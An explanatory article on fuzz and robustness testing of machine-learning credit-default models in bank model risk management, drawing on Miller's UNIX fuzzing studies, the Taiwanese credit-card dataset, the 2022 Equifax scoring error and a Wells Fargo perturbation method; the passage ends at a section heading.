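# Fuzz Testing of Machine-Learning Models in Bank Model Risk Management

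## What is fuzz testing, and why would a bank apply it to a model?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The inputs may be random noise or altered copies of real ones. Programmers have used the method since the late 1980s, mostly to find bugs and security holes in ordinary programs. A bank can also apply it to a machine-learning model, such as one that estimates how likely a credit-card client is to default. The tester feeds the model thousands of invented or slightly altered client records and looks for impossible outputs, predictions that jump when almost nothing about the client has changed, and results that break a rule the model should obey. Banks seldom call this fuzzing and more often speak of robustness, sensitivity or perturbation tests.

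### Origins

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, logged on to an office computer from home during a thunderstorm. The storm caused noise on the phone line, which added stray characters to his commands and crashed the programs that read them. Miller offered the problem to a graduate class as a project. Three teams tried it and one succeeded, according to the university's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote.

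The successful team built a program named fuzz, which produced streams of random characters up to 100,000 bytes long. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed these streams to 88 utilities, including text editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. Between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung (looped without end) on each of six versions, and only one utility was tested on the seventh. IBM's AIX had been through commercial product testing, and 24.5% of its utilities still failed. One of the most common causes was a loop that kept writing characters into memory after the space for them had run out. The study appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1990.

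The method still found bugs thirty years later. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) updated the old tools and ran them in 2020 with the same definition of failure. On Linux, 9 of 74 utilities crashed or hung (12%), compared with 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, another UNIX descendant (19%). Earlier studies by the same group had found failure rates of 9% on Linux and 7% on macOS, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison textbook calls the rise "both surprising and discouraging". The comparison is rough because the list of utilities changed between studies. Some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and a random test that takes little effort would have caught them.

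### The parts of a fuzz test

Most fuzz tests now begin with seed inputs, which are valid inputs from which the tester makes all the others. The original fuzz program generated every random stream from scratch. Most programs check the format of an input first, so purely random input seldom gets any further. When Miller's group tested windowed applications in 1995, they found more bugs as they gave the random input more valid structure, because the tests reached further into each program. Lending software also checks the format first, so an application form full of random symbols tests the form's own checks, while a real application with one field altered will usually reach the model.

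The fuzzer next mutates, or changes, the seed input. Testers often call a small mutation a perturbation. The change may be random (adding noise to the income field) or deliberate (swapping one postcode for another). The fuzzer then runs the target on the mutated input, records the output, and uses an oracle to determine whether that output counts as a failure. An oracle is the rule or reference that separates right behaviour from wrong. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Many fuzzers also track coverage, which measures how much of the target's behaviour the inputs have exercised, and keep any input that increases it as a further seed.

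When a case fails, the tester has to save it in a form that somebody else can replay. The scripts of Miller and colleagues kept the input and the memory dump from each crash, and the fuzz program let its user fix the random generator's starting number to reproduce the same "random" stream. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in current practice the fuzzer logs each anomaly for later triage and debugging. For a model, the record also has to include the model version. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, notes that a model's behaviour may change whenever its training data change, so a failure found in March may not reappear after the bank retrains the model in June.

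### A credit model to test

For example, *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a public dataset from Taiwan in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has 23 input fields for each of 30,000 clients. Five fields describe the client and the account: credit limit in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), sex, education, marital status and age. The other 18 give the repayment status, the bill amount and the amount paid for each of the six months from April to September 2005. Repayment status is coded as −1 for paid on time, 1 for one month late, and so on up to 9 for nine or more months late.

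The outcome is whether or not the client defaulted. OpenML, another public repository, lists 6,636 defaults, or 22.12% of the clients. A model that predicted "no default" for every client would therefore be right about 78% of the time but useless to a lender.

A model trained on these records takes the 23 fields and returns a probability of default. To fuzz it, a tester might start with the record of a client who paid on time in all six months (the seed input), add NT$100 to the September bill, run the model on the original and changed records, and compare the two probabilities.

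### Deciding what counts as a failure

The UNIX studies used a crude oracle, or rule for deciding whether a program passed. A program failed only if it crashed or hung, so a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass, to use an example from the University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter. This oracle would catch almost no errors in a credit model, because the model is mostly arithmetic and returns a probability for nearly any row of 23 numbers. If the model returned 8% and that was badly wrong, it would still pass.

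The tester cannot look up the right answer either, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the easy example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Anybody who knows the calendar rule can check its answer for 1900. But no rule gives the correct probability of default for an invented client, who never borrows and so never repays or defaults. Even for the 30,000 real clients, the data show only whether they defaulted, and the real probability of default is unknown, according to the dataset's description. The problem is older than machine learning, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" systems.

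Testers get round the problem by asking for less than the right answer. Five kinds of oracle suit a bank's model.

| Oracle | What counts as a failure | Example on the credit-card model |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | The output cannot be a legitimate answer | The model returns a default probability of 1.3, or no number at all |
| Excessive change in prediction | A small perturbation moves the output by more than a set limit | NT$100 more on the September bill lifts the probability from 12% to 45% |
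| Broken metamorphic relation | Outputs for related inputs do not relate as they should | Changing September from "on time" to "one month late" lowers the predicted risk |
| Disagreement between two versions | Versions that ought to agree give different answers | The development copy scores a client at 10% and the production copy at 30% |
| Breach of a business rule | The output, or the decision based on it, breaks the bank's policy | The system recommends a higher limit for a client three months behind, which policy forbids |

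The third row uses a metamorphic relation, a rule that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must also be related in a certain way (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed testing with such relations in 1998. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the seed input and *x′* for the mutated one. If *x′* differs from *x* only in a later September payment, the relation requires *f(x′) ≥ f(x)*. The tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either probability, and can use the same relation to check any number of generated pairs, which makes large-scale testing practical.

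Strictly speaking, the excessive-change oracle is also a metamorphic relation. It requires |*f(x′) − f(x)*| ≤ δ for every *x′* within the perturbation budget, the limit on how far a test may move an input from its seed. It has its own row because someone has to choose both the budget and δ, and the number of failures depends heavily on those choices.

Some of these oracles give stronger evidence than others. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, suggest asking what one could point to in defense of such an oracle's verdict, and the same question applies here. The tester can point to arithmetic for a probability of 1.3 and to the written policy for a policy breach. A disagreement between two versions proves that at least one is wrong or that somebody changed something, but agreement is weaker evidence because both versions can contain the same error.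 For an excessive change, the tester can point only to a threshold that the bank chose.

Some metamorphic relations are more certain than others. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the relation as a necessary property of the function under test, and in credit it can be hard to say what is necessary. Few lenders would dispute that more late payments should not lower the predicted risk. The effect of a higher credit limit is less clear. It lets a client run up more debt, but lenders also tend to give high limits to clients they already trust, so a model could reasonably associate a higher limit with either higher or lower risk. A doubtful relation produces false alarms. When Terragni's group ran metamorphic tests on language models and checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. Language is more ambiguous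 than a repayment code, so the figure does not transfer to credit models, but a validator should still expect some false alarms. A model can also satisfy every relation on the list and still contain bugs, as *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns.

### Model risk, and what held-out accuracy leaves out

Most of the terms banks use for checking models come from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies. A model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not qualify. Model risk is the potential for harm (in the guidance, chiefly financial harm) from decisions that rely on a model's output. Even an accurate model of credit-card default becomes risky if a bank starts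 using it to price mortgages.

Validation is the critical assessment of whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie. It relies on what the guidance calls effective challenge, which is criticism from objective experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be frank, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. How much scrutiny a model needs depends on its materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects.

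Validation has three components. A review of conceptual soundness evaluates whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as clients, products and markets change.

Outcomes analysis usually relies on held-out data, records the developers kept out of training. If the model predicts default well for these clients, that is good evidence that it has learned something general. But the held-out clients come from the same source as the training clients, and most are ordinary. Suppose the developers hold back 9,000 of the Taiwanese records and the model has a fault that affects one client in 10,000. On average, fewer than one held-out client would trigger it, and one wrong answer would change measured accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point,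 too little for anyone to notice.

Other inputs never occur in the data. Repayment status has ten documented codes, so six months allow a million histories, and 30,000 clients can show at most 3% of them. Many of the missing histories are impossible (a client who was on time in August cannot be five months late in September), but many others are merely uncommon. The model will return a probability for any of them, but there is no held-out record to check whether that probability is sensible.

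A model can score well on test data and still fail on other inputs. At Google, Odena and Goodfellow (2018, *TensorFuzz*) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and deliberately left an unsafe calculation in it. The network reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but in all ten runs their fuzzer found an input that did. They also compared a sound network with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely, as a firm might do to save computing costs. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images, yet for 70% of the images tried, the fuzzer found an altered version on which they disagreed. The alterations were not tiny, with shifts of up to 0.4 per pixel, but Odena and Goodfellow judged that nearly all such images still showed a clear digit. Credit models differ from these networks, and the first fault was planted, but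 the same reasoning applies to them, because perfect agreement on a test set is weak evidence of how models behave on inputs between and beyond its records.

Some bank validators already use tests that resemble fuzzing. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of experience managing model risk, recommends two such tests without calling either one fuzzing. Noise sensitivity testing adds small perturbations to inputs such as income or credit score and measures how far the predictions move. Invariance testing changes details that should not matter, such as the formatting of an application, and checks that the output stays the same. The paper classifies both as outcomes analysis. They fit the Federal Reserve's definition of that term only loosely, because a perturbed client has no real-world outcome to compare with the prediction. For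 the same reason, an ordinary comparison of predictions with outcomes cannot replace these tests.

### Neighbouring practices

When a bank fuzzes a credit model, it is testing the model itself, and the tool may be a few lines of code that add random numbers to a table. But "AI fuzzing" often means using AI to fuzz ordinary software. The best-known case is Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source programs since 2016. Since 2023 Google has used AI models to write fuzzing targets, the code that connects a fuzzer to the program under test. In July 2026, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that an AI agent would also write repairs for some of the bugs. A bank can sensibly use both kinds of fuzzing, since the software that reads application files can also have bugs.

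Sensitivity analysis is the method most similar to fuzz testing, and the two overlap. It typically varies one input or a few in a planned way to learn how strongly the output responds, such as how much the average predicted risk rises with each month of late payment. A fuzz test looks for individual failures. The average response may look smooth even when a small change in input would make the predicted risk jump for a handful of clients. The terms are used loosely, though, and Sudjianto and Zhang describe their noise tests as sensitivity analyses.

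In economic stress testing, the bank imagines a coherent bad event, such as a recession in which unemployment rises and house prices fall, and estimates its effect on the model's predictions or the bank's losses. All the inputs change together, as they would in a real downturn. A fuzz test needs no economic scenario and may change a single field for a single client.

In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try, sometimes with automated help, to make a system do a particular harmful thing, such as approve a fraudulent application or reveal another client's data. They may well use a fuzzer, but they judge success by whether the attack worked. In a fuzz test, every breach of the oracle counts, including the many that no attacker could profit from but an honest client might trigger by mistyping a bill.

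## What do wild and malformed inputs reveal?

The crudest way to fuzz a model is to skip seed inputs, feed it large volumes of random data and watch how it reacts. Hall and Burt (2019) call this a random attack in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, an early guide to using the test in credit modelling. They recommend it to anyone who doesn't know where to begin, because it can reveal unexpected software and mathematical bugs.

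### A random attack on the Taiwanese data

Hall (2019) also published working code for such an attack, using the Taiwanese credit-card records. Hall trained a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on 20,946 clients and kept 9,054 for testing. The code generated a million fake clients by drawing a random number for each of the 23 fields, from a range extending about a third beyond the lowest and highest values in the test data. A second version of these rows had about 15% of the values blanked out.

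The model returned a valid probability for each of the two million rows, so it passed by the standard of the UNIX studies, which counted only crashes and hangs. Hall had no automatic way to detect subtler problems and found them by plotting the predictions in order and reading the extreme rows.

Blanks in some of those rows could push a prediction alarmingly far in either direction. One invented client was between five and six months late in June, and the repayment status for the other five months was blank. The model put the probability of default at 0.1%. Another client was 93 years old, had an education code of 7.4 and was nearly ten months late in every month. The model put that client's probability of default at 50%, which rose to 70% when the code blanked the July and August bills.

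The attack also tested a much narrower range of clients than its million rows suggest. The code resets the random generator to the same seed for each field, so all 23 fields rise and fall together. A client with a high credit limit is always old and far behind on payments. Without the blanks, the million clients lie on a straight line through the space of possible clients, and the test never tries a high limit with a good repayment record. Setting the seed once, before the first field, would fix this. A validator who reads "one million random inputs" in a test report should ask how the tester generated them.

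A bank shouldn't count a random attack as evidence that a model predicts default well or badly, because no 93-year-old with an education code of 7.4 will ever apply for a card. The attack can test the software around the model, especially the checks that should stop a bad record before it reaches the model. To test that software, the tester has to send the rows by the same route as a real application. Hall's code calls the model directly, so it shows what would happen if every input check failed, but not whether a lender's checks would have worked.

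The objection is also weaker than it looks, because some inputs that seem impossible turn up in real data.

### Seven kinds of bad input

Randomly generated inputs produce bad records only by chance. A tester can check the common faults faster by introducing each one into a real record, having first written down how the system should respond.

| Fault | Example | What a sound scoring system does |
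|---|---|---|
| Missing value | The September repayment status is blank | Follows a written rule for that field: ask for the value, refer the case to a person, or fill in a substitute whose effect the developers have tested |
| Wrong type | "Two months" in a field that takes numbers | Rejects the record and names the field, and never turns the text into a zero or a blank without telling anyone |
| Negative or enormous amount | A payment of −NT$5,000, or a bill of NT$50 billion | Rejects amounts that the field's definition rules out, and refers those that are only extreme |
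| Wrong unit | Annual income in the field for monthly income | Compares the figure with other evidence, such as a payslip, and queries a large mismatch |
| Code read as a quantity | 999, meaning "unknown", in the age field | Converts the code to a missing value before scoring |
| Unseen category | Education code 7, when the model knows only 0 to 6 | Stops, or uses a group that the developers set up for new codes, and logs the event |
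| Impossible combination | Six months late, with no bill in any month | Checks the fields against one another and refers the record |

Missing values deserve the most attention because they are so common. Hall's training data had none, so the model could not learn what a blank means, but it still produced predictions. When Hall set the September status of every test client to blank, the average predicted risk was 16.5%, the same as for the lowest-risk code in the data and slightly below the 17.5% for clients who had paid on time. For one client with a limit of NT$40,000 who was two months late in September, blanking that field cut the predicted risk from 59.5% to 15.1%. If a data feed lost the field one night, the model would rate a batch of late payers as fairly good risks, and the lender would get no error message.

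A unit error is harder to catch. A monthly income of NT$600,000 is unusual, but some people earn it, so a range check will accept it. The system has to compare it with a second piece of information. Values of the wrong type tend to cause visible errors, unless an earlier program has converted them.

The Taiwanese dataset has a problem similar to the 999 problem. Its records contain two undocumented repayment codes, −2 and 0. In a later course notebook, Hall (2020) labels −2 as "no consumption" and 0 as "use of revolving credit", which means carrying a balance from month to month. The 2019 model treated all the codes as ordinary numbers, so a client who did not use the card (−2) ranks one step better than a client who used it and paid on time (−1), although nobody chose that ranking.

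A strict input check would not have solved this. At least a quarter of the clients have a 0 for September, so a system that rejected every undocumented code would have rejected all of their records. The education field also contains the undocumented codes 0, 5 and 6, while the documentation lists only 1 to 4. In the later notebook, Hall uses a fixed list to group these extra codes under "other". A code of 7 is not on the list, so it would stop the program with an error. This is inconvenient but safe, whereas the 2019 model would have scored the record.

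Rules about amounts and combinations of values need the same care. The lowest bill in the data is −NT$339,603, presumably because the client had overpaid or received a refund, so a rule against negative bills would reject real clients. Another client's record shows a seven-month delay in each month from April to July, then a two-month delay in August and September, with a bill of NT$150 every month and no payments. A delay can't stay at seven months for four months if nobody pays, but the record is in the data. The client did not default, although the model in the later notebook gave an 89% probability that she would. Before a bank switches on a rule against "impossible" records, it should run the rule on its existing customers and count how many it would reject.

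### Outside the training range

If a bad value gets past the checks, its effect depends on the type of model, because each type behaves differently outside the data envelope, the range and combinations of values in the training data.

A hypothetical model, trained on monthly incomes up to NT$200,000, predicts default from monthly income alone. An applicant who earns NT$50,000 a month enters the annual figure, NT$600,000, instead. The model uses *x*, the income in thousands of NT dollars, to compute a score *z*, which it converts to a probability of default with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The table compares four such models that make roughly the same prediction at the applicant's true income.

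| Model | Rule | *x* = 50 (true) | *x* = 200 (edge of the data) | *x* = 600 (typing error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | *z* = −0.5 − 0.02*x* | 18.2% | 1.1% | 0.0004% |
| Tree ensemble | Same answer for every income above 150 | 18% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Neural network with units that level off | *z* = −0.5 − 4 tanh(*x*/200) | 18.5% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Neural network with units that keep rising | *z* = −0.5 − 0.02*x* + 0.05 max(0, *x* − 180) | 18.2% | 2.9% | 99.98% |

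The linear model's score continues along a straight line without limit. Converting the score to a probability hides this, because *p* stays between 0 and 1, but the model still becomes practically certain that the applicant will repay. A tree ensemble splits the range of each input at a finite number of points, and its output stays constant beyond the last one. A neural network can do either, depending on its activation functions. The network in the bottom row has a slight bend at an income of NT$180,000, where it may have had few clients to learn from. The bend makes little difference within the data, but by NT$600,000 the network predicts that a safe applicant is almost certain to default.

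All four outputs for the typing error are valid probabilities but badly wrong, so an oracle that checks only for invalid outputs would miss them all. The tree ensemble's flat output is less extreme than the others, but it is still a tenth of the right figure.

With September status set to two months late for every test client, Hall's model predicted an average risk of 55.7%. The average stayed the same up to ten months late, which is later than any status in the data. A tree ensemble should behave this way, and Hall thought the result reasonable. But few real clients are more than two months late, and Hall warned that predictions for them deserve little confidence, whatever the predicted risk. Hall suggested referring such clients to a human case worker or using a simple business rule instead.

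### Do low payments produce high risk?

The article by Hall and Burt includes a chart from a more organised search on the same data. According to its caption, low payments in the two most recent months "result in strikingly high probabilities of default". The search code in Hall's notebook lets readers check the basis for claims like this.

The search started from the client with the NT$40,000 limit and changed only four fields: the repayment status for September and July, and the two most recent payments. Ten values for each field gave 10,000 combinations. The predicted risk ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%.

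A validator should first check the client's starting risk. The model gave this client a 59.5% risk before the search began, so the worst of 10,000 combinations added only 1.4 percentage points.

The validator should also check which values the other fields took. For each pair of payments, the chart shows the highest prediction across all values of repayment status. The predictions shown at low payments therefore come from the worst repayment history in the search, such as five or six months late, and a reader could easily mistake the effect of lateness for an effect of the payments. Another table in the notebook separates the two effects by keeping this client's actual small payments (NT$1,326 and NT$1,355) and changing only the September status to paid on time. The predicted risk falls to 16.3%, so for this client at least, small payments alone do not produce a high probability.

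The search's values were also spaced too widely. Those for the most recent payment were about NT$106,000 apart, while half of all clients paid NT$2,100 or less, so the first value after zero was higher than nearly every client's payment. Many of the combinations that lowered the risk had payments of several hundred thousand NT dollars on a NT$40,000 limit, and Hall noted that payments above the limit are unrealistic.

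Finally, this behavior may not be a fault. A client who is months behind and pays nothing probably is a bad risk, and Hall had constrained the model before training so that a larger payment could never raise the predicted risk. A validator could still object to the size of the effect, but would need real clients with similar records to support the objection. The search is useful for showing where to look. A clearer concern in the same results is how heavily the model depends on a single field, the September status.

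### The Equifax error

In March 2022, wrong inputs to credit scores affected real borrowers. Equifax, one of the largest US credit reporting agencies, sells lenders credit scores and the attributes used to calculate them, such as whether a consumer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer regulator, reports that on 17 March Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores. The new code used a fixed date instead of the current date to calculate some attributes. The scoring formulas were sound but received wrong attributes. The CFPB described the cause as "test code" that Equifax had put into live use.

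Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, partly fixed the error on 6 April and finished on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024).

The estimates of the damage measure different things. In a public statement that August, Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, and stressed that most scores had not moved. The regulator's order counts only scores that were too low. More than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost 25 or more. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites a big bank that reported wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average shift of 8 points. A wrong score does not always change a lending decision, but the regulator concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms.

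The January 2025 order imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's poor handling of consumers' disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. It must now review any system change likely to materially affect consumers' files or reports, and monitor the results of its changes. Equifax has also agreed to a larger class-action settlement of $100 million for around 4 million people, as Manins reported in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The settlement was still a proposal in October, according to KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), and Equifax denies wrongdoing.

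A lender almost certainly could not have caught the error by fuzzing its own model. The wrong scores were within the normal range, so an input check would not have rejected them, and no test of the lender's model can reveal that a supplier has sent 690 when it should have sent 715. To notice the error, the lender would have had to watch the incoming scores for a sudden shift or compare them with another agency's.

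The lender could have estimated the effect of such an error with a fuzz test. The tester subtracts 10 or 25 points from each past applicant's score, reruns the decisions and counts how many change. A lender that already had this count could have judged within hours whether to stop automatic refusals while Equifax investigated.

Equifax was better placed to find the fault, but random fuzzing would probably have missed it there too, because the faulty server kept returning plausible scores. The test needed a metamorphic relation about time: if a consumer's file stays the same and the current date moves forward six months, the attributes that depend on the date should change predictably. Because the date was fixed in the code, none of them would have changed. Running the same files through the old and new code on the same day could also have exposed the fault.

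Some lenders can use the date test too. Equifax (2022) acknowledged that certain lenders had built their own scores from its data and also needed corrected data. A lender that calculates a value such as "months since the last late payment" in its own software can make the same mistake as Equifax, and can find it by running a few hundred test files with the clock changed.

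## How do small changes to inputs reveal an unstable credit model?

Most input errors are small. For example, an applicant rounds her income, or a payment arrives the day after the bank takes its monthly snapshot. No input check will reject such a record, and a good model should return almost the same probability of default as it would for the exact figures. If the probability jumps, the model may have fit noise in its training data, and two nearly identical clients could get different decisions.

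*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this kind of instability. All four authors worked in the model risk group at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but the views are their own, not the bank's. They call the method a robustness test, but it has most of the parts of a fuzz test: real clients' data as seed inputs, random perturbations, and a measure of how far the predictions move. It has no oracle, because they set no limit above which a movement counts as a failure.

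### From one client to one number

The tester takes a client's record and makes *K* slightly altered copies, all within the perturbation budget. The model scores the original and all the copies, and the tester calculates the client's root perturbed prediction volatility (rPPV), which is the root mean square of the changes:

rPPVᵢ = √[ Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² / *K* ]

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for client *i*, and ŷᵢₖ is the prediction for that client's *k*-th copy. The ArPPV for the whole model is the average rPPV over all clients.

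Suppose a client has a 0.10 probability of default, and four altered copies score 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.18. The changes are 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.08. Their squares add up to 0.0066, which divided by four is 0.00165, and the square root of that, about 0.041, is the rPPV. The worst change, 0.08, is about twice as large and comes from the fourth copy. If the tester had stopped after three, the rPPV would have been about 0.008.

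The rPPV doesn't show whether a change in score would change the lending decision. If the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.15, one of the four copies would be refused. Another client whose four copies all scored 0.14 would have almost the same rPPV (0.040) but would get the loan every time. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 counts the same as a rise to 0.18.

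Averaging over clients can also hide severe instability for a few of them. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 clients an rPPV of 0.008, and another gives 990 clients 0.005 and the other ten 0.30. Both have an ArPPV of about 0.008, but the second model is too unstable to use for those ten clients. Prakash and colleagues note that a tester can measure the worst case by using the largest change instead of the root mean square. But the largest change tends to grow with the number of copies, *K*, so it is only comparable between tests with the same *K*.

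A related test compares the perturbed predictions with what the clients actually did. *Robustness*, from the guide to the PiML model-testing toolbox, explains that the software perturbs the test records ten times and reports how far a performance measure falls, such as the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. The test assumes that the perturbed client would have had the same outcome as the real one, which is reasonable for small changes. Prakash and colleagues report both comparisons but prefer to compare each new prediction with the original one, because a comparison with the outcome mixes instability with errors the model was already making.

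### Making the noise

For numeric fields, the basic method adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The change to field *j* is

Δx = ε × *b* × σⱼ

where σⱼ is the field's standard deviation, *b* is the budget, and ε is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. If September bills had a standard deviation of NT$70,000, a 5% budget would produce changes with a standard deviation of NT$3,500, and nearly all of them would be smaller than NT$10,500.

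The random numbers for different fields are correlated in the same way as the fields themselves. One client in the Taiwanese data had bills of NT$19,549 in May and NT$19,920 in April. Clients with a high bill in one month tend to have a high bill in the next, so the noise usually moves both bills in the same direction, whereas independent noise would often raise one and lower the other.

This "raw" noise has the same size for everyone, which suits a field with evenly spread values. Bills and payments are heavily skewed. A change of NT$3,500 is trivial for a client who owes NT$300,000 but more than triples a bill of NT$1,000. Prakash and colleagues therefore offer an "adaptive" version. They sort each field into bins with equal numbers of clients, measure the spread of values in each bin, smooth these figures across neighbouring bins, and replace σⱼ with

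σ̃ = *s* × σⱼ / min(*s*_max, σⱼ)

where *s* is the spread around this client and *s*_max is the largest spread in any bin. If *s* is NT$700 for clients with small bills and *s*_max is above NT$70,000, then σ̃ is also NT$700. The 5% budget now changes those bills by about NT$35 instead of NT$3,500.

PiML handles skew differently. It adds noise to a client's rank in the field, then converts the new rank back into a value. The new value always occurs in the data, but it can be far from the original. In the guide's example, the values are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50, and a slight increase in rank turns a 3 into a 40.

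What a tester finds can depend on the type of noise used. *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024) compares raw noise, rank-based noise and noise from a statistical model of the data on several boosted-tree models. Two of the models were hard to tell apart under raw noise but easier to tell apart under the other two types. One badly overfitted model performed worst at every noise level.

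Whole-number fields, such as age and repayment status, need rounding after the noise is added so that the model doesn't receive values like 1.3 months late. But rounding cancels any change smaller than 0.5, so a 5% budget would almost never change a field with a standard deviation of 1. Prakash and colleagues therefore enlarged the noise for these fields but did not report by how much, so the 5% figure does not describe the noise added to repayment status.

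Even a one-step change in repayment status can be large, and Hall's 2019 model depended heavily on the September status alone. Prakash and colleagues give delinquency status as an example of a field that is risky to perturb, because moving a client from one state to another is a large disturbance. But in their experiment they treated the six repayment fields as ordinary whole numbers and perturbed them.

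### A distance between categories

Sex, education and marital status have no natural scale, so the method defines the distance between two categories as the difference between their default rates, divided by the largest such difference in that field. Each field's distances therefore run from 0 to 1. To perturb a client, the method adds up the distances over the three fields and draws at random from the category combinations whose total is within the limit, which is the budget times the number of fields. It can then reject a set share of the draws and keep the original client, so that not every copy changes.

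With three fields and a budget of 20%, the limit is 0.6. The paper's default rates give these distances:

| Change | Difference in default rate | Distance | Possible at a 20% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University to high school | 2.1 points | 0.12 | Yes |
| University to graduate school | 3.8 points | 0.21 | Yes |
| Married to "others" | 0.1 points | 0.03 | Yes |
| Married to single | 2.3 points | 0.97 | No |
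| Male to female | Any | 1 | No |

At this budget, the test never changes a client's sex or moves anyone between married and single, so in practice it mostly tests education. The table also shows a flaw in the scaling. Married and single clients have more similar default rates than university and graduate-school clients, but the method puts them more than four times as far apart because the largest difference in the marital field is small. The authors acknowledge that their distance is only an approximation and may not match an expert's view of which categories are alike.

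### Why the test stays inside the data envelope

The random attack in the previous section deliberately used inputs outside the data envelope. A robustness test needs inputs inside it, because the test is meant to show how the model treats real clients. Prakash and colleagues therefore move any number that falls outside the field's range back to the nearest observed value. They also allow only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. In a dataset with one field for Sundays and another for working days, this rule would prevent the test from creating a Sunday that is also a working day.

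These precautions can still let impossible records through, because the range rule checks each numeric field separately and the correlated noise preserves only the linear relationships between fields. For example, suppose a client was on time in August and one month late in September. If noise raises the September status by one, the client becomes two months late only a month after being up to date. A tester can catch such cases by running the bank's consistency rules on the perturbed records before scoring them.

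A tester can also limit the test to fields that are likely to be wrong. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used loan records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and perturbed only the fields an applicant could alter. The paper studied deliberate manipulation, but the same restriction suits tests for honest mistakes. An applicant may misstate her income, while the bank's record of her last payment is much less likely to be wrong.

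### Three models on the Taiwanese data

Prakash and colleagues tried the method on the Taiwanese credit-card data with a linear model, a boosted-tree model (an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) and a neural network. They made 100 perturbed copies of each test client, with a budget of 5% for numeric fields and 20% for categorical fields. The table shows how well each model ranked clients and its ArPPV when only the numeric fields changed.

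| Model | AUC, training data | AUC, test data | ArPPV, raw noise (correlated / independent) | ArPPV, adaptive noise (correlated / independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.422 / 0.378 | 0.118 / 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.521 / 0.456 | 0.159 / 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.499 / 0.426 | 0.149 / 0.139 |

The linear model's predictions changed least under all four kinds of noise, and the boosted trees' predictions changed most. Correlated noise, which is more realistic than independent noise, also changed predictions more. When all six bills rise together, their effects on the prediction add up, whereas independent changes partly cancel out.

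The size of these movements is less clear. Prakash and colleagues define ŷ for a default model as the predicted probability, so an ArPPV of 0.422 would mean that 5% noise moves the linear model's prediction for an average client by 42 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests a much smaller movement. If the linear model is a logistic regression, it converts a score *z* into a probability. Noise with the same correlations as the data moves *z* by 5% of its standard deviation across clients. For a model with an AUC of about 0.745, that standard deviation is about 1, so *z* moves by about 0.05. This would change a predicted risk of 20% by about 0.8 percentage points. The enlarged noise on repayment status would raise this figure, but is unlikely to raise it to 42.

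The rest of the paper also points to a smaller scale. In tests that perturb single fields with a 2% budget, the paper treats an rPPV above 0.1 as high and values below 0.008 as no cause for concern. It gives no unit for the values in the table, which may be changes in *z* or may have been rescaled. A reader can use them to rank the models but should not convert them into percentage points.

The models' stability ranking also depends on which fields change and by how much. The neural network was slightly steadier than the boosted trees when only numeric fields changed, but it became the least stable of the three models when categories changed too. Prakash and colleagues explain that the network relied more heavily on sex, education and marital status. Since a 20% budget does not change sex, education probably caused most of the difference. The boosted trees were the steadiest when only categories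 changed. When all fields changed, they also became steadier than the linear model at larger budgets.

### Why the authors chose the boosted trees
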